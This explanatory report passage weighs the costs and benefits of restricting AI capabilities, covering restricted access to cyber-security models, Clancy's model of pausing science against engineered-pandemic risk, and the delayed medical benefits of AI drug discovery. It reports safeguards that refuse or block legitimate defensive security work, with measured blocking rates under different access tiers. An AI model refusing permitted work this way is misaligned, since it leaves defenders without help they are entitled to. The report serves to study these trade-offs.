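In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, about one in a thousand of those who would need such tools had access to it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

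Most hospitals and water companies waited at least eight weeks, until the June expansion, and only some gained access then. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme from April. Independent researchers waited until October for a general route to Mythos, and they still can't apply for Red Team Access. A small security-testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. It also needs separate approval to use the model for customers, which matters to a town council or small clinic that has no security team and hires such a firm.

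Organisations outside the programme can still benefit from it. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital without Mythos is safer once it installs the update, but it doesn't get the model's help with its own network, locally written software or incidents in progress. The loss therefore falls mainly on organisations whose systems differ from those of the large suppliers, and on countries that rely on software few Glasswing partners maintain.

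Access to a model is also less useful if the model refuses the work. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, its head of product management told Axios that the safeguards might also divert some legitimate security work. Safeguards may still block permitted tasks even for approved users.

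Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports an Anthropic test of how often safeguards blocked Opus 5.5 on multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

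The test consists of attack-like tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards stop ordinary defensive requests. It does show how much the rules limit independent researchers who have permission to test a client's system. They can get only Defense Access, under which the model succeeds 8% of the time instead of 68%. Complaints and test results like these show that the restrictions hinder defensive work, but not how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

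### The dispute over keeping the models restricted

Anthropic defends the restriction by arguing that a freely available model would help attackers before defenders could fix the vulnerabilities it found. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Astra later took over the institute's hardened test network, as the previous section described. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

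The repair backlog strengthens this case, because maintainers who can't keep up with reports from friendly researchers would do worse against criminals who exploit flaws without reporting them. According to CyberScoop, three security groups concluded in a joint report that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. The backlog also limits what a head start can achieve, since Commey's window helps only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute.

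Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the premise that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The post also objects that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic defends the secrecy by saying that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users. Instead, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later confirm what it recorded and when. This is a good check against inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders can't use it today to judge how serious the hidden flaws are.

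Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting flaws. The institute's result and the tests by Mozilla and the security company XBOW are evidence that it has some advantage. If Schneier on Security is nevertheless right that Mythos is nothing special, then excluded defenders lost little, but the restriction also did very little to protect the public.

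VulnCheck gives a different reason to doubt the danger. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That low number could mean either that the threat was exaggerated or that the defence worked, since a programme that gets flaws fixed before criminals learn of them should also keep exploitation low.

Critics can also object to who decides which defenders get access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, so a company that decides who may use its model is also deciding whom to sell to. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government at the highest level.

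### A partial ledger

| Entry | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws selected defenders found | At least 129,000 verified by partners, 5,500 by Anthropic | Independent checks; how many they would have found with public models |
| Flaws they repaired | Over 9,300 patches | Patch counts from most partners; how many users installed them |
| Open-source repairs | 421 on the dashboard in September, 217 in the ledger in November | A consistent count |
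| Time to patch a serious flaw | Two weeks on average, early in the project | Flaws that remain open |
| Harm those defenders prevented | One anecdote: a bank stopped a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer | A total in money or lives |
| Friction from safeguards | Blocking rates on attack-like tests; reports of high refusal rates | The rate for honest requests |
| Losses of excluded defenders | Lobbying and complaints | Attacks that access would have prevented |
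| Misuse the restriction prevented | No direct count | An estimate of what attackers would have done with the model |

The first three rows count flaws and patches, which can't be used directly in the basic sum because most flaws never harm anyone. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year but warns that it is hard to estimate. If giving Mythos to every excluded defender would have cut this cost by 1%, each month of exclusion cost about $420 million. If the same release would also have let criminals raise the cost by 2%, each month of exclusion instead saved a net $420 million or so. Both percentages are invented, and the table doesn't rule out either.

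## A one-year pause in science: Clancy's estimate

Nobody has yet expressed the flaws and patches from Project Glasswing in lives or dollars. Clancy did use a single unit to compare the costs and benefits of a much larger restriction, a one-year pause in all scientific research. He drafted the estimate in 2023 and revised it in May 2024. At the time he ran a grant programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, where some people worried that speeding up science might do net harm.

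Clancy considered a pause in all science, rather than only in dangerous research, because some measures speed up science across the board, such as better peer review or more visas for skilled researchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that funders do choose between projects where they can, but he wanted to know whether these broader measures are good on balance. He left out dangers from AI itself because academic science isn't the main driver of AI progress.

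Clancy models the danger that small groups or even individuals may at some point learn to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the years after that point the "time of perils". A one-year pause in science would delay the start of this period by a year, but it would also delay later gains in income and health. The loss is smaller than a full year's progress, because some progress continues without new science. Clancy assumes that the pause eventually sets health back by about seven months and slows income growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year.

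### A parent's choice

Clancy begins with a parent whose child will be born on the day the time of perils starts. The parent can't prevent the time of perils but can delay it a year by pausing science. Let d be the added annual chance that a person dies in an engineered pandemic, and let U be the welfare of a whole lifetime.

If science continues, the child spends one more year in danger. With probability d, the child dies and loses U, and the grandchild is never born, which loses another U. The expected loss from the year of science is therefore 2dU.

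Discoveries take decades to reach people, so only the grandchild benefits. If higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by a proportion x and better health raises it by y, the benefit is about (x + y)U. The two sides are equal when

d* = (x + y)/2

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income and values a year of healthy life at 2 units of welfare. He estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. That adds about 0.0025 units to each year of life, which is 0.125% of the value of a healthy year.

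Clancy estimates y from life expectancy, which was 72.8 years worldwide in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy attributes about 56% of that annual rise, or 0.19 years, to science, which lengthens a life by 0.261%.

The break-even risk is therefore (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2% a year. If the time of perils adds less than that to the yearly chance of dying, the parent should let science continue. Clancy doubts that x and y are wrong by much more than a factor of two, so he puts the break-even risk between 0.1% and 0.4%.

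The answer also depends on how far ahead the parent looks. Counting great-grandchildren raises the loss from the pause to 3dU and the benefit to 2(x + y)U, so the break-even rises to about 0.26%. It rises because Clancy assumes that the gains from a discovery last. If they faded after a generation, looking further ahead would favour the pause.

### The same sum for the whole world

Clancy's full model replaces the family with the world's population and adds dates. He estimates that research takes 20 years to become technology in the leading economies and another 54 years to reach the average person. In his model, the time of perils starts in about 15 years. A pause today would begin to protect people then, but the average person wouldn't lose the benefits of the delayed research until 74 years from now.

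He solves the model in two versions. The simpler one, in which population grows at a constant rate, has a break-even of 0.1545%, the source of the 0.15% in the first section. In the version he prefers, he fixes the number of births, so that he counts people who die early but not people who are never born. He also lets health gains shrink over time. The break-even for this version is 0.1315% in his results table but 0.12% in his introduction.

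A yearly risk of 0.13% would mean over 10 million deaths a year, roughly the number of excess deaths in 2021, during the covid-19 pandemic. Clancy uses much lower forecasts from biosecurity experts and from "superforecasters", who have a strong record in forecasting contests.

| Added yearly risk of death | Rate | Deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | about 170,000 |
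| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | about 3.1 million |
| Break-even, preferred version | 0.1315% | about 10.5 million |

On these figures, science should continue. Without any time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The superforecasters' figure lowers this to 68, and the experts' figure lowers it to 48. The pandemics the experts forecast would therefore wipe out a large share of the value of science, about 30%, but science would still do more good than harm.

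The exact date when the time of perils starts hardly matters either. In the simpler version, the break-even falls only to 0.132% if that period would otherwise begin next year.

The result depends more on whose welfare counts. Many people alive now will still be alive in 15 years, but few will be in 74. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which only existing people's interests matter, would count most of the danger in this model but little of the benefit, and would probably prefer the pause. The model exaggerates this effect because Clancy, for simplicity, assumes that all the benefits arrive after 74 years, although some discoveries reach people much sooner.

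### Discounting for an unpredictable future

Clancy discounts future benefits because past trends may stop being a guide to the future, not because he thinks people's welfare matters less if they live later. Transformative AI, a nuclear war or some other upheaval could change the world so much that nobody could say whether an extra year of science had helped. He puts the chance of this at 2% a year and assumes that the pause makes no difference after such a change.

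An effect t years away therefore gets a weight of 0.98^t, the chance that the old trends still hold. The weight is 0.74 for the start of the time of perils, in year 15, and 0.22 for the benefits of science, in year 74.

Most of the 2% comes from a 1.6% yearly chance of transformative AI, which is within the range an Open Philanthropy panel gave. Clancy adds 0.3% for a break in economic trends and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI. The forecasts he uses for pandemics imply a much lower total, between 0.05% and 0.7%. He chose 2% knowing it strengthens the case for a pause.

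He doesn't report how the break-even changes with the rate, but his formula for the simpler version makes it easy to calculate. With all his other inputs fixed, the results are:

| Yearly chance that past trends stop holding | Break-even added mortality |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.42% |
| 2% (Clancy's choice) | about 0.15% |
| 3% | about 0.06% |
| 4% | about 0.03% |
| 7% | about 0.0035% |

At a rate of 4%, the break-even is below the experts' forecast of 0.0385%, so on their figures the pause is worthwhile even if humanity is certain to survive. Someone who thinks transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years should use a rate near 7%, which puts the break-even only slightly above the superforecasters' 0.0021%. So Clancy's conclusion that the benefits of science easily outweigh its risks if extinction is left out depends on transformative AI probably being decades away.

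These results also depend on counting unpredictable benefits as zero. That seems reasonable if a powerful AI could redo a year of human research in a week. But it understates the benefits if the knowledge would still be useful after the upheaval, or if being healthier and richer beforehand would help people come through it better.

### Adding extinction

The mortality figures include the people who die if humanity goes extinct, but not the loss of everything that would have happened afterwards. To include that loss, Clancy assigns a value V to the future after present trends end. He measures V in years of present world welfare, so V is 100 if that future is worth as much as 100 years of 8 billion people living as they do now.

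Let dₓ be the yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils. One more year of exposure then costs about

dₓ × V

(The exact formula also multiplies by the chance that humanity would otherwise reach that future, which is close to 1 here.) This is the catastrophe term r × S in the report's basic sum.

Clancy derives a dₓ of 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) from the superforecasters and 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) from the experts. The experts' extinction figure is about 140 times the superforecasters', while their mortality figure is about 20 times as high.

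In the preferred version, the discounted net gain from a year of science equals about 11 days of present world welfare using the superforecasters' mortality figure and 8 days using the experts'. Subtracting dₓ × V gives the following totals.

| Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Net gain from a year of science, superforecasters | Net gain from a year of science, experts |
|---|---|---|
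| Extinction term left out | +11 days | +8 days |
| 100 | +11 days | −0.4 days |
| 1,000 | +10.5 days | −75 days |
| 20,000 | −0.6 days | about −1,640 days |

Using the experts' figures, the expected harms of a year of science outweigh its benefits if the future is worth more than about 95 years of present welfare. Using the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years. In the simpler version, the thresholds are about 470 and 91,000 years, respectively.

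The extinction term decides the sign because nothing else in the model can grow so large. Going from no pandemics to the experts' mortality figure lowers welfare by only about three days' worth. But the extinction term rises in proportion to V, and people can reasonably disagree about V by a factor of thousands. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has said he expects some 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If they were ten times as rich as people today, each year would count for a little over two of today's, and 10,000 such years would be enough to reverse the superforecasters' result.

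Discounting the distant future limits V. Clancy calculates that the future is worth 19,000 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 0.05% a year and 95 years at 1.4%. The US government's 2023 guidance recommended 1.1% for effects in the very long run. At that rate V is about 130, so on the experts' figures the pause is worthwhile in his preferred version but not in the simpler one.

The benefits of science come late, so a low discount rate favours continuing science if the estimate leaves out extinction. Once extinction is included, a low rate on the distant future favours the pause, because the value extinction would destroy counts for more.

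Without discounting, very small probabilities can dominate the calculation. Clancy notes that a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of present welfare. If so, even the risk that superforecasters estimate is far too high to accept. Some readers will see this as a reason for extreme caution, and others as a reason to distrust the method.

### Where the forecasts came from

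Both sets of figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About 170 people made forecasts, argued with each other online and revised their answers. Only 14 of them were biosecurity experts.

The organisers asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. For the years up to 2100, the median answer was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among experts. Clancy raised these figures to allow for the chance that AI transforms the world first, then fitted a jump in yearly risk around 2037 or 2038. To estimate deaths, he assumed that a pandemic killing 1–10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%.

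The extinction figures have a weaker basis. They come from a survey after the tournament, which 73 superforecasters but only seven biosecurity experts completed, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.01% among the superforecasters and 1% among the experts. With the experts' estimate, a future of 95 years is enough to outweigh the benefits of science, but that estimate is the median of seven people's answers.

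The superforecasters' estimate isn't very stable either. Their median before the tournament was 0.1%, ten times as high, which would lower their threshold from 19,000 years of present welfare to roughly 1,900.

Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, for several reasons. The participants who best predicted each other's answers gave lower risks of extinction. People who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general. He suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. Experts also have a limited track record on this subject. An earlier panel's estimates implied between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks in 2013–2022, and one seems to have happened.

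These reasons have some force, but knowing what other people will say about pandemics is different from knowing about pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. That weakens the case for preferring superforecasters, although being right about the next three years may have little to do with being right about 2100.

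### Newer forecasts of biological risk

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and newer surveys cover AI directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

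Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so the higher number is the relevant one for anyone who accepts the experts' reasoning.

Clancy's estimate depends on how many people an epidemic would kill as well as how likely it is. If the average epidemic killed 10 million people, a rise in probability from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 120,000 more expected deaths a year. That is an added mortality of about 0.0015%, slightly less than the superforecasters' figure. The added mortality would reach the break-even of 0.1315% only if the average epidemic killed nearly 900 million people.

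In the same study, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if governments made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, these measures could remove most of the danger that a pause in science would remove, while giving up far fewer of its benefits.

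A later survey allows a rare check on such opinions, because its forecasts can be compared with the results of an experiment. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% without the models and 27% with them. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although the samples were small.

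After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that novices with AI were five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what newer ones can do.

These surveys improve the mortality part of Clancy's calculation. They covered outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths (or, in the later survey, $1 trillion in damage), so they don't provide a new estimate of extinction risk.

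### Hurrying through the danger

In Clancy's baseline, only an upheaval such as transformative AI ends the time of perils. Scientific progress makes that period start sooner but can't change when it ends, so each year of progress adds a year of danger. If science could also end the danger, through better vaccines or early detection of outbreaks, faster progress might be safer.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2020 and later developed it with Philip Trammell. As Clancy describes the 2020 model, a larger economy creates more risk each year, but a richer society also spends more on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous but brings the safer society closer, so the total risk can fall. (How quickly people switch to safety depends on how little they value extra consumption as they get richer, which a later section takes up.)

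Suppose it takes 20 years of research to get from the first dangerous discovery to an adequate defence. Doing research 10% faster throughout would shorten the dangerous period to about 18.2 years. At the experts' yearly extinction risk, that would cut the total risk from about 0.46% to 0.42%.

On this view, if a one-year pause comes before the dangerous discovery, it delays both the discovery and the defence by a year, so the dangerous period is just as long. If it comes during the dangerous period, people spend an extra year without the defence. The pause reduces the danger only if something outside science, such as AI, will end the dangerous period on a date that the pause doesn't change.

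There is some evidence that research shifts toward new dangers. Clancy notes that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned covid-19, and that US funding for infectious disease research jumped after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. The tournament's experts also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from 0.41% to 0.13% on Clancy's adjusted figures, though the superforecasters expected it to barely fall.

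But research attention is only the start of a defence. If new science normally takes 20 years to become technology, as Clancy assumes, work that begins after the first attack may come too late to defend against the second. A defence could also depend on things that faster science doesn't speed up, such as building factories or persuading governments to cooperate.

Clancy tests a weaker version of the idea, in which better science makes the time of perils less dangerous without ending it. He guesses that an extra year's worth of science would cut the risk by 0.26%, the same proportion by which it cuts ordinary mortality. For the total risk of extinction to fall, the cut would have to be about 2%, nearly eight times his guess. At a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, the danger lasts 50 years on average, so each year must become about 2% safer to offset one added year of danger.

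### Clancy's own bet

Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good. He gives a 25% chance that the experts are right about the scale of the danger and, if they are, a 50% chance that a pause could still delay it. A pause might fail because the necessary discoveries may already be in published papers, and AI could make them usable without any new science. In that case, stopping science would only lose its benefits. He also gives a 50% chance that faster science could not end the danger sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

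A 6% chance of being wrong is reassuring only if the loss in that case is moderate. Clancy acknowledges this but chooses not to multiply the probability by the loss, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. With his numbers, the expected loss would exceed the expected gain if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out any extinction risk that faster science would remove, which could push the threshold much higher. Many people who think humanity will survive the next few centuries would value the future at more than 2,000 years of present welfare.

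Clancy advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, just as a government can promote economic growth while subsidising clean energy. This works if there are measures that target the risk itself, and the 2025 survey suggests that there are. His advice is less helpful where the only way to lower a risk is to withhold the capability that creates it.

### From average science to one AI capability

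Clancy's result is about an average year of all science, including cancer research, agronomy and materials. Applying his break-even directly to a single AI capability would be a mistake, because that capability may provide a small part of the benefit and a large part of the danger.

In Clancy's model, the break-even risk is roughly proportional to the benefit. Suppose that withholding a biology model would forgo 1% of the benefits of a year of science but avoid half of the danger (both shares are invented). The break-even risk would fall by a factor of 50, from 0.1315% to about 0.0026%. That is still just above the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0021%, but far below the experts' 0.0385%. On the experts' figures, restricting the model could therefore be right even if stopping all science would be wrong and extinction were impossible.

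By contrast, a general model that helps with every field of research but adds little to what a skilled virologist can already do would have a much higher break-even than average science.

Clancy also assumes that a pause covers the whole world. When a single developer withholds a capability, substitutes can shorten both delays, possibly by different amounts, as in Commey's model.

Another objection is that past returns may not persist, but Clancy already allows for some decline. He assumes that science and technology will raise incomes by only 1% a year, half the rate at which American incomes have grown since the 1950s, and his preferred version makes health gains progressively harder to achieve. Some of his other inputs are guesses, including the assumption that half of the rise in life expectancy comes directly from science. But with extinction left out, the benefits would have to be about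 70% smaller than he estimates to reverse the result using the experts' mortality figure, and about 98% smaller using the superforecasters' figure.

The 74-year delay may be the least suitable input for AI. At Clancy's discount rate, a benefit that arrives in 20 years has three times the weight of one that arrives in 74. A model that anyone can use on a phone could spread much faster than the technologies in his data, which would strengthen the case against withholding it. If a model only designs drug candidates, the drugs would still need trials, factories and clinics before they could benefit anyone.

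## Does a later capability mean a later benefit? Medicine and self-driving cars

Clancy assumes that a one-year pause in science eventually sets health back by about seven months, a pass-through of roughly 60%. Estimates of the benefits lost by holding back AI often assume 100%, so that releasing a model a year late delays its cures by a full year. Whether that is right depends on what else has to happen before the cures are available.

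Suppose a restriction holds a capability back for D years, but its product would have waited s years anyway, perhaps for a place in a trial. The benefit then comes D − s years late, or on time if s is larger than D. Longer restrictions therefore have a higher pass-through. When s is one year, a six-month restriction doesn't delay the benefit at all, a two-year restriction delays it by one year (a pass-through of 50%), and a five-year restriction delays it by four years (80%).

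### From a target to a patient

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes that activity, test it in cells and animals, and choose the best version as a candidate for human trials.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project to a candidate | 2.5–4 years | not given |
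| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | about 70% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

The first row comes from *AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI. The other rows are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Regulators then review the results. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

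Multiplying the three pass rates gives a 6–7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will get through Phase 3. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve around 12% of candidates, a share that has changed little in decades. The two sources may count different sets of drugs, but by either figure most candidates fail.

So far AI has mainly shortened the stage in the first row. Insilico says it now needs 13 months on average to reach a drug candidate, which would save between a year and a half and three years. If a laboratory could have found the same drug by older methods, losing the model can't delay that drug by more than the time the model would have saved, even if the restriction lasts a decade. This limit doesn't apply to drugs that nobody would have found without AI.

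### More candidates or better ones

Pass-through also depends on whether trials have room for the extra candidates. Suppose trials can take ten candidates a year and 12% of them are approved. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Tested in a year with the model | Tested without it | Approvals forgone per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 candidates are already waiting for trials | 10 | 10 | 0 |
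| Without the model, laboratories design only four candidates a year | 10 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 30 candidates are waiting, but the model's designs succeed twice as often and go first | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |

In the first case, the model only makes the queue longer, so pass-through is zero. A queue at the factory would have the same effect. In the second case, discovery is the bottleneck, so pass-through is one. The third case also has a queue, but the delay loses more benefit than in either of the other cases because better candidates would have replaced worse ones in it.

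Real drug development has some features of each case. KSL cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey which found that most AI spending goes to designing molecules, while the main bottlenecks are elsewhere, particularly in the long trials that prove a drug works. That sounds like the first case. But when the biotech company Nimbus put a promising psoriasis pill called zasocitinib up for sale in 2022, Takeda outbid "almost every biopharmaceutical company" and paid $4 billion, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. Companies wouldn't compete like that if they already had plenty of equally good candidates. Excellent candidates seem to be scarce even though ordinary ones have to wait, so it matters a great deal whether AI produces better drugs or only produces drugs faster.

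### What AI has delivered so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with a decision due in early 2027. Takeda tested it in two Phase 3 trials with more than 1,800 adults, and AJMC (2026) reported that psoriasis scores improved by at least 90% in between 52% and 61% of patients. Zasocitinib also beat an existing pill in a head-to-head trial.

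People dispute how much of this is due to AI, since Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, but the timing is informative either way. The molecule existed by the end of 2022, and more than four years will have passed by the time regulators decide on it. If Nimbus had found it a year later, patients would probably get it about a year later, because Takeda had no reason to delay a $4 billion drug.

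Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), is a clearer test of AI because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, estimates that conventional methods would have taken three to four years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself.

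*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the Phase 2a trial of 71 patients. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). The intervals are wide and overlap, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the difference between these averages.

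Phase 3 began in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, the trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 sites in China and should run until the end of 2029. This trial alone will take longer than the roughly two years AI saved at the start.

Other AI drug candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get beyond an early trial. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis across companies in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 but only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same Phase 2 rate as conventional drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable Phase 2 comparison, 45% against 29% for the industry. Both comparisons use small samples, and they differ partly in the success rate they give for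 conventional drugs.

For patients, a rise in Phase 2 success from 29% to 45% would matter more than a rise in Phase 1 success from 70% to 85%. If nothing else changed, the Phase 2 rise would increase drug approvals by over 50%, and the Phase 1 rise by about 20%. Insilico's co-chief executive told City News Service that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late trials. His caution is persuasive because he has a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

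There is less to report on diagnosis. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. It may make trials more reliable, but Singh points out that it assesses samples and doesn't design drugs.

### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. At that speed, a year's delay would postpone about ten years of ordinary progress, so b in the basic sum would be ten times as large.

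In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) asks where the results are. She also recalls that a student's paper, cited as early evidence, turned out to be fraudulent. It claimed that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. Slow progress so far doesn't refute Amodei's prediction, which is about much stronger systems. The harder problem for his prediction is that even a perfect molecule has to go through trials.

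Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective treatments go through faster, as the covid-19 vaccines did. The statistics partly support him. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so if rentosertib were twice as effective, its trial would need 80 people instead of 320. But doctors would still have to treat each patient for 52 weeks to learn how their lungs do over a year. Detecting rare side effects also requires large trials, however effective the drug is. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000.

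Simulated patients might eventually replace some of this work. KSL describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that shared its predictions for several prominent trials with Reuters before the results were known. It has been right about five of six. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the record is interesting but far from conclusive. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel prize in chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that "we don't have good computer models for patients". Better models could raise the success rate of trials by keeping likely failures out of them, even if each trial took just as long.

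Institutions can change too. In autumn 2026, US health regulators announced measures to speed up drug trials. If the measures work, fewer drug candidates will have to wait, and withholding a useful model will deprive patients of more benefit than it does now.

### When the restriction covers only biology

Few safeguards hold back all of medicine. A filter that blocks only questions about viruses would hardly have affected the development of rentosertib or zasocitinib, because both are small molecules that act on human proteins. A filter that also blocks molecular design, as Fable 5's still did after its August update, could directly affect work on drugs like these.

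Anthropic's 85% cut in diverted questions was mostly in questions about everyday health, so it is weak evidence of how often the filter stops a drug developer. For a laboratory that gets vetted access from Anthropic or OpenAI, D is only the wait for approval. If approval takes two months while the team is busy with animal tests anyway, patients lose nothing. A laboratory that fails the vetting has to use a weaker model or older methods, and may lose all the time the stronger model would have saved.

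The benefit lost to a biology safeguard also depends on how much the model helps in a real laboratory. Active Site tested this in its trial with novices, introduced in the previous section. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned people to the two groups at random and switched off the models' safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find out which chemicals and equipment to use.

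Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them, but the models may still have helped a little. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

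So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

If the model adds little to what people can do in a laboratory, withholding it prevents little misuse and delays little legitimate work. In the invented example from the first section, the restriction prevented 1,000 deaths but also kept 5,000 lives from being saved. If the model were only a tenth as useful to everyone, those figures would fall to 100 and 500. Delay would still be the worse choice, but the net loss would be 400 lives instead of 4,000.

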